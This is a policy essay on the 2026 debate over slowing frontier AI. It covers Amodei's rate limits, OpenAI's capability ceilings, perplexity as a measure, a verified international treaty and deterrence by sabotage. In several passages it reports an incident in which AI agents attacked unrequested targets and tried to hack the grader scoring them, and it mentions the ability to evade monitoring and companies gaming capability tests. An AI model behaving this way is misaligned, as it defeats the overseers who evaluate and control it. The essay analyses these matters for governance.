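Suppose, for illustration, that next year's AI would prevent 1% of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year. A one-year delay would then mean 600,000 deaths that AI could have prevented. But if the delay also lowered the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by 0.01 percentage points, it would save an average of 800,000 of the roughly 8 billion people alive. Someone who agrees with Trump that the catastrophe can't happen should count only the 600,000, while anyone who thinks a year of safety research would cut the risk by a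 full percentage point should find the delay easy to justify. Nobody has a reliable figure for how much a delay would reduce the risk, and without one the argument from lives can't settle whether to slow down.

The calculation also favors Andreessen's side by assuming that slower progress at the frontier delays treatments by the same amount. Delaying the next frontier model would not affect the clinical trials that new drugs still have to go through, which take years, or stop hospitals from using existing models far more than they do now.

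The economic argument against slowing down is stronger in the short run. Garekar writes that Trump sees light regulation of AI as supercharging the American economy. If investors expected slower progress, they might quickly cut spending on data centres and chips. Productivity gains from better models would arrive later and are harder to estimate, so a government considering a slowdown would see its costs well before it could judge the benefits.

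### A slowdown protects incumbents

Sacks called Amodei's proposal "regulatory capture", the process by which an industry gets rules that serve its own interests. Chinese analysts agreed. In Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), Liu Dian of Fudan University argued that established companies could afford safety tests and audits but later entrants would struggle to. The newspaper also pointed out that Amodei's essay appeared the day after reports that Anthropic planned to raise $100 billion by selling shares, and that the company had signed contracts for tens of billions of dollars of computing power.

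Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver gives the charge some support. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he wanted the waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety. Antitrust law normally forbids leading companies from agreeing to improve their products more slowly, and for good reason.

Trump, however, made nearly the reverse complaint, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". The same rules can't both ruin the leading companies and entrench them, so it matters which rules are in question. Audits and safety teams cost roughly the same for a small developer as for a large one, so they favour incumbents unless the law exempts smaller companies. But a speed limit that applies only to the most capable models holds back the leaders while a company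 a year behind can keep catching up. The charge of protecting incumbents therefore applies better to some kinds of steering than to slowing.

The critics also have commercial interests. Many leading Chinese developers publish open-weight models, and the Global Times says Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face in spring 2026. Strict testing before release would heavily burden these developers. A commercial motive on either side is a reason to examine the proposed rule closely, but it isn't evidence of whether the danger is real.

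### "They will not stop"

The premise that China will not stop can mean several things, and the evidence for them is uneven.

One argument against slowing down is that China won't slow down alone, and this claim is well supported. China's latest Five-Year Plan makes using AI a main strategy for development, and local governments offer AI companies funding and cheaper rent. Gao and Xu also argued publicly for continued or faster progress.

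It could also mean that China would carry on if the United States slowed down first. That is likely too, because Gao's reasons did not depend on what Americans do. On 30 November, two days before the Hong Kong forum, Amodei and Altman disclosed that their companies had slowed some internal work, and the Chinese advisers were unmoved. This is weak evidence, because two days is a short time and the companies could reverse their decisions. The disclosures are stronger evidence against a prediction made in September by Ma Jihua, a Chinese industry analyst quoted by Qi, that "No company will actually slow down."

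The third meaning is that China would refuse even a verified agreement that bound both countries equally. There is hardly any evidence on this. The plan Beijing rejected came from an American executive who wanted to keep democracies' lead "as large as possible". Lian Jye Su of the research company Omdia said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, which leaves open how it would respond to one it had helped shape. By early December 2026, neither government had publicly offered the other equal limits on pace. After meeting Xi in November, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", but neither side announced a limit on development.

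The American argument is therefore a good one against a long slowdown by the United States alone, but a much weaker one against negotiating. Beijing's rejection of unequal limits doesn't show whether it would accept equal ones. Likewise, the American ambitions for a lasting lead that Chinese analysts cite don't show whether Washington would accept equal limits.

### Does talk of a race create one?

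In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argued that there was little evidence that China was racing the United States to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Chinese policy had put more weight on applying AI across the economy. He warned that talk of a race could create one, because Americans justify racing by saying that China already is, which then gives China a reason to start.

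When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in spring 2023, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, objected that it would "simply benefit China". Yet Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* cites a March 2023 survey by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in which most experts took a negative view of developing large language models. That November, Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, called the repeated development of foundation models "a tremendous waste of social resources". Li had a commercial motive, since Baidu already had such a model and would gain if others built on it, but the survey and his remark are still not what one would expect if China were racing towards AGI.

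The evidence that the race is real is much stronger in late 2026. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese laboratory Z.ai, described recursive self-improvement as a critical path to AGI but warned that it would create new risks for human oversight. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs. His impression is that Chinese companies increasingly take AGI seriously, but not yet superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. So the laboratories may now be racing towards AGI, even if the Chinese state is still more interested in applications. Two countries can also compete hard for customers and military advantage without either aiming at superintelligence.

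This evidence is compatible with Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning, because the race began after years of race talk, but it doesn't confirm it. Chinese companies may have changed course because large models turned out to work and to sell, which they would have noticed whatever American politicians said. Separating the two explanations would require knowing what Chinese executives and officials were responding to. There are hints that American language has some influence. Liu Shaoshan, who leads research on robotics and AI in Shenzhen, told the Global Times that an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people describe AI as settling national security, but Liu was commenting on Anthropic, not explaining a Chinese decision.

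Changing American rhetoric and chip controls might relieve some of the pressure on Chinese laboratories to pursue AGI if the rhetoric and controls helped create that pressure. If the pressure came mostly from commercial success, milder speeches in Washington would make little difference, and China would slow down only if its government saw its own reason to.

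## The case for slowing the frontier while keeping a lead

Dario Amodei agrees with President Trump that the United States must stay ahead of China in AI, but thinks the country is far enough ahead to be careful. He would slow frontier development in democracies and keep advanced chips out of China, so that Chinese laboratories could not overtake them in the meantime. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made a related proposal to limit how capable AI may become before its safeguards are ready. Both plans come from companies that would have to obey the limits and could also profit from them.

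### Why safeguards need more time

Amodei argues in the September essay that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023 because developers would have had no good use for the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any great extent, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

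Two developments changed Amodei's mind. The first is that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, he writes, mainly because it has become good at helping to build its successors. The second is the Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the grader scoring their work. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

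To make a model safe, researchers have to find its faults, work out the causes and check that a repair holds. Suppose this takes nine months. If engineers produce a new model every twelve months, the researchers finish in time to apply what they learned to the next one. But if AI helps the engineers produce a new model every six months, the researchers fall further behind each time, even though they work as fast as before.

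This reasoning assumes that AI speeds up capability research more than safety research. In the November essay, Amodei himself expects AI to be among the best defences against carelessly built AI, so faster progress should help defenders too. But the assumption is plausible, because a computer can score a model's code automatically, while judging whether a model is trustworthy takes people and time.

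Amodei believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment, but he gives no measurements to support this judgement. His point about 2023 also complicates the timing of a slowdown. If researchers can learn far more from the models of 2026 than they could from those of 2023, they may learn more still from the models of 2027. A country that could slow down only once would therefore want to do so as late as was safe, and nobody knows when that is.

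Slower progress would also give political institutions more time to act. In June, Amodei compared them to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. With more time, legislatures and the public could decide how to use AI before companies decide for them.

### What would slow down, and who would have to join

Under the September plan, companies would keep training models but take longer to align and safeguard them, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so. The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

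- Embedded evaluators would work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's. They would examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished products, and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei expects some of this to need government support.
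- The United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as compliance could be verified.

Export controls are meant to let the democracies slow down without losing their lead. If they slowed down and China did not, Chinese laboratories would normally catch up. Anthropic argues that these laboratories have world-class talent and that a shortage of compute holds them back, although they have stayed close by exploiting loopholes in the controls. Testifying for the company before a Senate committee, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. On this view, tighter controls give American companies more time to be careful without requiring China's agreement.

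*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that the United States cannot stop the spread of frontier AI with export controls. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, makes a similar case that the controls have not locked in an American advantage as Amodei expected. The plan could still work without a permanent barrier, but only if the controls delay China more than caution delays American companies. Whether they do depends on the size of the lead and on how well customs officers and chipmakers enforce the rules.

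### From a pledge to a law

By November Amodei wanted a federal law. Anthropic had long relied on what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that a responsible practice is possible and competition makes others copy it. He says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that once a few had done so, rivals almost always became more interested in that practice.

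Competition of this kind probably works best for practices that cost little and appeal to recruits and customers, such as publishing safety research. Slowing down reduces revenue, and a rival gains more by ignoring a slowdown than by copying it. Amodei also concedes that a company influences others more when it leads, and that by leading it speeds up the whole field. A law limiting the pace of development would not depend on rivals wanting to imitate Anthropic.

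The November outline also gives courts a role. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's view that companies that comply with the new law should still be open to lawsuits for harm they cause through carelessness, and that liability alone would not be enough to ensure safety. In response to worries about China, Amodei backs three chip bills, Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Anthropic also took some first steps by itself, including delaying its next training run by at least six weeks.

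Amodei still rejects a full stop, partly because he believes that careful companies can make the risks very small. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts his belief more than he argues for it. The belief matters because a modest slowdown could be enough if alignment mainly takes care and a few years' work, but might only postpone the same danger if alignment needs a scientific breakthrough that nobody can schedule.

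### OpenAI's rising limits

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* starts from the belief that AI should maximise human empowerment. Altman and Brockman treat this as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit superintelligence. They propose "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and say progress past each threshold "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place" (quoted in Downes, 2026, a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*). Altman added that the limits could rise as confidence in safety grew and people became more capable (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than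 surrender human control.

Amodei wants to limit how fast AI develops, while OpenAI wants to limit how far it can develop before safeguards are ready. Under OpenAI's proposal, a company may develop AI as fast as it likes until it reaches the threshold, and then has to wait only if its safeguards aren't ready. This gives the proposal the trigger that the British and Dumfries House principles lack, but how much it would slow anyone depends on how hard the safeguards are to build.

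*Coordinated pausing*, an earlier paper by Alaga and Schuett, proposed that outsiders or developers test models for dangerous capabilities, and that developers pause together when a model fails a test. Its trigger is a specific danger, such as skill at building weapons, whereas OpenAI's is general ability. Using general ability would catch dangers that nobody had thought to test for, but it would also hold back models that posed no danger.

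Downes calls the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is about right if the developer decides when its own safeguards are sufficient, but too harsh if someone else does. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) notes that Altman and Brockman name no outside verifier or government overseer.

### Perplexity as the yardstick

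Limiting capability requires a way to measure it. OpenAI's suggestion, from its chief scientist, is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from one simple process, learning to make these predictions. During this stage, which developers call pretraining, the model sees an enormous amount of text and learns to guess the next fragment of a word.

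Suppose a test has three fragments, and the model gives the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4, which is their geometric average. Perplexity is the inverse of this average, so here it is 4, meaning the model was as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely fragments. A better model that gave every correct fragment a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss. The two models' losses would be about 1.39 and 0.69, where lower is better.

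The Rupture Brief reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's internal code, which OpenAI keeps out of training so that a model cannot do well by memorising the answers. It also reports that models began to solve open problems in mathematics once the loss had fallen to about 0.76, which is a fall in perplexity from 2.7 to 2.1. This seemingly small difference compounds over a long text. Over a passage of 100 fragments, a model with the lower loss would rate the correct text about ten billion times as probable as GPT-3.5 would.

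Under Pachocki's plan, companies would not cross a first limit until their ability to monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. He acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's figures shows competitors where the company stands, but thinks the need for shared safety measures matters more.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the measure has kept working while many standard tests became obsolete, and that falling loss has accompanied better performance in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. The measure also reflects gains from better training methods, which a limit on compute would miss. A researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, prefers perplexity to compute for this reason but doubts that it is exactly the right metric (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

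A loss figure is less suited to OpenAI's own principle. Altman and Brockman want to limit how far AI gets ahead of people, and a loss figure doesn't compare AI with people. Someone would still have to decide what loss would mean AI is too far ahead.

### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published the company's loss curve and praised loss as a research tool, but found three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

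The most basic is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for successful answers. Much recent progress has come from this stage. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, sets OpenAI models' losses beside their scores on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
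| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the best loss of the four but scored below both o1 and o3. A loss limit of 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is more capable. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet show the same pattern on a smaller scale, scoring 130, 133 and 140 with nearly the same loss.

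Kaplan also objects that companies could move the number by changing how they train or test a model. For example, if a model's total loss over a file is 76 and the software that splits up text cuts the file into 100 fragments, the loss per fragment is 0.76. Switching to software that cuts it into 80 longer fragments would raise the loss per fragment to 0.95, although the model would predict the file just as well. A limit would tempt companies to make their models look weaker than they are, the reverse of their usual incentive. Outsiders would struggle to detect this at present, because each company runs the test on its own private code. Even between honest companies, only the slopes of the curves are comparable.

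Kaplan's remaining worry is that, under a limit, companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks "may be a more dangerous path". The Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI's agents attacked the grader, suggests that rewarding a model for high scores may teach it to seek them by any means. Anthropic also warns, as Lorica reports, that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Capability might then jump when the limit rose.

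In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that capability scores among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity still rose 52 per cent as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the result carried over to the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would carry over, especially once a cap had pushed companies towards other methods. Halving the speed would be a serious failure for someone who wanted to stop AI development, but it might be close to what Amodei is asking for, since he wants progress to continue at a lower rate, provided the remaining progress did not come from riskier training.

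Kaplan instead proposes tracking several measures at once, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Several measures would be harder for a company to manipulate than one, and the speedup of AI research is much closer to the danger that worries both companies. But a limit based on several measures needs a rule for when they conflict, and companies would argue over that rule. Whichever measures were chosen, an outside body could keep a test secret and run it on every company's models. This would prevent most of the gaming and solve the problem with private code, and the embedded evaluators Kaplan also recommends could supervise the testing.

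### Permission to coordinate

If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to delay better models, they could break American antitrust law, and good intentions are not a reliable defence. Amodei therefore asked for a waiver, and he calls some forms of coordination "legally challenging".

Congress could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law. The Justice Department could also state in advance that it did not intend to challenge a particular agreement, which would be quicker but would not stop customers from suing. Or Congress could set the limit itself, so that companies would not need to agree on one with their rivals. Amodei's November outline points towards this last route, which makes an exemption less important, though companies might still want permission to share sensitive safety findings.

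OpenAI's plan may need less government approval because, as Kaplan describes it, Pachocki suggested that each company adopt the common limits individually. American courts do not treat parallel decisions as illegal in themselves, but they can infer a secret agreement from them, so cautious lawyers would probably still want a government's approval.

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse" and offers another way to structure safety talks. That suspicion is reasonable if the exemption is broad, because companies could then discuss prices or launch dates in the name of safety. They would have much less to exploit if the exemption covered only test results and a published ceiling, and an official had to be in the room.

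### Who gains from a slowdown

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's fears are genuine but argues that all of his proposals benefit Anthropic. In Karpf's judgement, the company was winning the race in September. It was preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion, and it wanted the government to require its rivals to do the testing it already did. Karpf writes that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, similarly thinks that slowing the frontier "functions like a moat".

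Whether a slowdown helps the leader depends on the kind of limit. Suppose the leading company scores 150 on some scale of capability, a follower scores 140, and both gain 20 points a year. The follower is six months behind. A ceiling at 150 would let it catch up in those six months. A rule that halved both companies' rates would keep the gap at ten points but double the leader's advantage in time to a year. OpenAI proposes a ceiling and Amodei proposes a rate limit, so each plan would have suited its sponsor in September if Karpf was right that Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI. Opponents of a slowdown have interests too. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, had dissented two days before Amodei's essay appeared, according to Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*.

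Amodei replies that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission, and that it supported regulation even when this brought accusations of regulatory capture. Mowshowitz thinks the company sometimes does the right thing to its own detriment and sometimes doesn't. Outsiders can't determine Anthropic's motives, but for policy purposes they only need to know whether the limits would hold once they began to hurt the company. Karpf expects Anthropic to revise its proposals at that point. A law would mean the decision was no longer Anthropic's to make, which is a good reason to prefer the November version of the plan.

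Karpf's criticism of embedded evaluators is harder to answer. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors are there because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. If the company paid them as much as its engineers, they would depend on it for their income. If they earned a fifth as much, they would eventually apply for jobs there. A law could require companies to give evaluators access and fund them through an industry levy, but the difference in pay would remain, as it does for many financial regulators.

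Sacks also made a simpler complaint, that the companies could just slow down. The AI Daily Brief lists this among the criticisms of the frontier employees' statement in July, and Landymore makes the same point in a joke about Altman. Asking for a common rule is not hypocritical, though, because a company that slows down alone mainly loses customers. Mowshowitz makes a stronger version of the complaint, that by racing to the front to set an example, Anthropic also pushes its rivals to race.

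### Asking China to stay second

Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". In September, Chinese critics interpreted this as a plan to keep their country behind. Even if both countries slowed equally, the American lead, measured in months, would grow, as a leading company's would, because the follower would need more time to cover the same gap. A government that regards AI as the basis of future power has little reason to sign such an agreement.

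His reply, in Mowshowitz's summary, is that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, so the evaluators and the limits within the democracies can go ahead without Chinese consent. This is a fair answer for a short slowdown, but the slowdown can last only as long as the lead allows, however much time the safety work needs. If researchers wanted two years and the lead allowed only six months, the democracies would have to speed up again with the work unfinished or offer China terms it could accept. The obvious offer is looser chip controls, which Amodei wants to keep tight.

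The controls therefore make it easier for the democracies to slow down alone, but they also make China less likely to join. Amodei may accept this trade-off because he considers powerful AI more dangerous in the hands of an authoritarian state. The Toda Peace Institute, responding to one of his earlier essays, reaches the opposite conclusion, arguing that if the risks are as large as he describes, governance "cannot stop at the boundary of a single democratic coalition". The institute would give a body with wider legitimacy, working alongside the United Nations, the power to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

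## The case for a verified international agreement

A slowdown that relies on a lead has to end when the lead is gone. People who think making AI safe will take longer than that want an international agreement in which each country holds back only if the others do, and can check that they are. They disagree about how much to restrict. Some would require common tests before a company releases a model, while others would stop the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades.

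### Why one country cannot stop alone

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose leaders expect superintelligence built with anything like today's methods to cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too but nobody else did, a company in another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. President Trump argues that America must keep racing because China would carry on if the United States stopped by itself. Scher and colleagues agree with him about China but conclude that America must negotiate.

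They want a halt rather than a slowdown because they doubt that developers will solve alignment before building superintelligence. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would be unacceptable, and they cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences. In it, 38 per cent gave at least that probability to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI outperformed people at every task, while most gave a lower figure. Someone who thinks the danger is small, or that ordinary engineering will remove it, has little reason to accept a treaty this strict.

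MIRI's researchers also disagree with Amodei about timing. His reasoning suggests saving a slowdown for later, when researchers can learn more from more capable models. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so a government that waits for the ideal moment may miss it. Waiting would also make an agreement harder to verify, because chips would spread to more places and governments would have more time to build secret data centres. A government could address both arguments by setting up inspections early and tightening the limits later. MIRI's staged version of the plan is similar, since it begins with transparency and confidence-building measures.

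### From a statement to a treaty text

The idea predates the debate of 2026. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafted a moratorium on dangerous AI development that borrowed from the treaties on nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe and controllable. Tens of thousands of people signed it. The statement puts the burden of proof on developers, but it doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agreed or how anyone would detect a secret project.

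The MIRI draft, from the following month, answers much of this. An executive council, at first only the United States and China, would run the agreement. A council this small could change the rules quickly as the technology changed, but other countries might well object to a ban administered by the two that had built most of the frontier models. The restrictions would last until, for example, alignment researchers had a record of solving problems over several years and experts agreed that their methods worked.

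The treaty would ban any new training run above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which the European Union presumes systemic risk. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, two open-weight models from 2025, each took four or five times the treaty's limit, so it would have prohibited training either of them. People could keep using existing models, and companies could keep building specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

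Some newer proposals are much less demanding. In July 2026, 170 countries took part in the first United Nations dialogue on AI governance, in Geneva. Two of its co-leads, Costa Rica's science minister Paula Bogantes Zamora and Finlay, propose in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026) that independent experts test each new system against agreed thresholds before release. They would also build a common safety baseline from existing frameworks and create a fund so that poorer countries could take part in the talks. Because testing would come before release, not before training, the plan would steer AI development more than slow it, but far more governments might sign it.

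### How inspectors would check a ban on large training runs

Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would begin by finding the chips that frontier training needs. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Governments would follow sales records from the factory, require owners to report their chips, and look for data centres that used suspicious amounts of electricity. Intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and surprise inspections would help find the rest.

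Scher and colleagues reject a voluntary register because China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips. Monitoring only newly made chips would also fail, because someone could train a dangerous model on old ones.

Developers would then have to declare their training runs. A run below 10²² operations would need no permission, and one between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. These thresholds fit the 16-chip limit fairly well. If each H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about a week to reach 10²² and about two years to reach 10²⁴, so a small laboratory could do modest work in private but couldn't cross the upper limit quickly.

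At the monitored sites, inspectors would have to determine whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one. Reinforcement learning makes this harder, because a model in training spends much of its time producing trial answers, which looks a lot like serving customers. Inspectors would also check that each permitted run used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would suggest forbidden research. They would need continuous physical access at first, though tamper-resistant devices built into the chips might later replace some visits.

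A violation at a declared site could be fairly easy to establish. Suppose a laboratory declares a run of 5 × 10²³ operations on 2,000 H100s, which should take about three days. If the chips are still training after a week, the run has passed 10²⁴ operations and broken the ban.

Evidence of hidden chips would be easier to dispute. Suppose customs records show 5,000 chips entering a country but inspectors can find only 3,400. The missing 1,600 would be worth about $50 million, and in a secret data centre they could complete an illegal run in about a week. But they might instead have been broken, resold or badly recorded. The government would get a chance to explain, and if its explanation was poor, the other governments would have to decide whether to impose sanctions based on a gap in an inventory. The world has millions of AI chips, so inspectors would need very good records to notice that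 1,600 were missing.

The agreement would have drawbacks even if it worked. Scher and colleagues concede that inspections could leak sensitive information, that industry and financial markets would suffer, and that the United States would give up its technological lead. Like OpenAI's ceiling, the limit on training would let followers catch up. These drawbacks make the agreement less attractive in Washington than Amodei's plan, but it removes the main Chinese objection to that plan, because China would help run the agreement and export controls would mostly target countries outside it.

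### Cheaper training and smaller clusters

The main weakness of counting chips is that developers need fewer of them each year to reach a given capability. Scher and colleagues cite research showing that better methods have cut the operations needed by a factor of about three each year. The table applies that rate to a model that would have taken 10²⁴ operations when the treaty began, again assuming each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second.

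| Years after the treaty begins | Operations needed for the same capability | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | about 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | about 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | about 80 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | about 27 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | about 9 days |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | about 3 days |

Soon after the fourth year, the model would fall below the level at which developers need permission. The best legal models would improve too, because a training run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve more each year. If the council cut its limits to a third every year, inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that such monitoring is possible and think it would be wrong anyway.

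Their answer is to restrict research that reduces the computing needed to train AI. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do this work, so governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and watch for secret projects. Even if the restrictions only slowed the yearly improvement from threefold to 1.5-fold, the computing needed would take more than eleven years to fall a hundredfold, instead of about four. But progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computing needed about sevenfold by itself.

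Restricting research is much more intrusive than counting chips, and it is the part of the plan that an authoritarian government could most easily abuse. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence would be worse for liberty, because a company that built and kept control of it might leave that power with one to ten people. This is a good reply if superintelligence is close, but if it is decades away, researchers would live under surveillance for a long time to prevent something nobody could yet build.

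Using AI is also becoming cheaper. In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of running a model to reach a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. Once someone had trained a dangerous model, many more people could therefore soon afford to use it. Scher and colleagues designed the treaty's checks for training, but they warn that governments would also need more invasive controls on use once a model could cause catastrophic harm or substantially automate AI research. By late 2026 companies were already using AI to build their next models, so negotiators who started from the 2025 draft would probably have to add such controls.

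### Deterrence as an alternative

States could also restrain one another by threat. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang call this mutual assured AI malfunction. If one state appeared close to building an AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and as a last resort they could bomb the data centres. The paper argues that this threat would deter states from trying to build such an AI.

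The three believe that states are already in roughly this position, because data centres are hard to defend and no great power would let another gain such an advantage. They would make the threat more stable by having governments explain in advance how they would escalate, and by keeping large data centres away from cities. They combine the threat with tighter control of chips and efforts to strengthen each country's own AI industry. The plan lets countries compete hard up to some point and needs no treaty or foreign inspectors.

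That point is hard to identify. AI improves gradually, with no signal as clear as a nuclear attack, and a spy who learns of a large training run can't tell whether it will produce superintelligence or a better programming assistant. A government could attack a rival over a commercial product, or wait for certainty and act too late. Advocates can answer that a vague threat still deters, because a state that doesn't know what would trigger an attack will stay well short of it. But few governments would risk war over an ordinary training run, so a threat to attack one may not be believable.

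Sabotage also might not work for long. The victim could restart from a saved copy of the model in another building, and cheaper training would make this easier, just as it would make a treaty easier to evade. Fear of sabotage would encourage states to hide their data centres or put them underground, which would make later inspections harder. An attack on a nuclear-armed country's territory could start a war. A quiet cyberattack carries less risk, but the victim may mistake it for a software fault, in which case it wouldn't act as a deterrent.

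Deterrence also does less to prevent accidents. It discourages states from seeking dominance, but a company could still lose control of a model that no foreign government had thought worth attacking.

The MIRI draft also relies on threats. If diplomacy and sanctions failed, members of the coalition could "disrupt, slow, or impede" a forbidden project. But the treaty would have countries agree beforehand on what counted as a violation, and inspectors would collect the evidence. Under deterrence alone, each government would have to judge its rival's intentions from its own spies' findings, while frightened.

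### What Washington and Beijing discussed in 2026

The American and Chinese governments repeatedly discussed AI in 2026, mainly incidents, testing and military use. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Experts from the two countries also discussed AI's dangers in informal "Track Two" talks at universities and think tanks. *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026) described these talks shortly before the September summit.

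Officials met in New York on 20 September to prepare for that summit. eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026) reports that they discussed a channel for each government to raise concerns about AI. The talks were part of wider consultations on trade. The Chinese state news agency, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive".

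At the White House four days later, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). People's Daily's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries competed in AI but had even more reasons to cooperate. Xi also proposed continuing the dialogue and jointly preventing the misuse of AI, according to the Chinese government's summary, relayed in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026). None of these reported remarks was an offer to slow AI development.

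At the summit, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with its next meeting due by November, and to set up a channel for dealing with serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each government would have to tell the other. The definition matters because an American official might have considered the Hugging Face breach, for example, a domestic matter between two companies.

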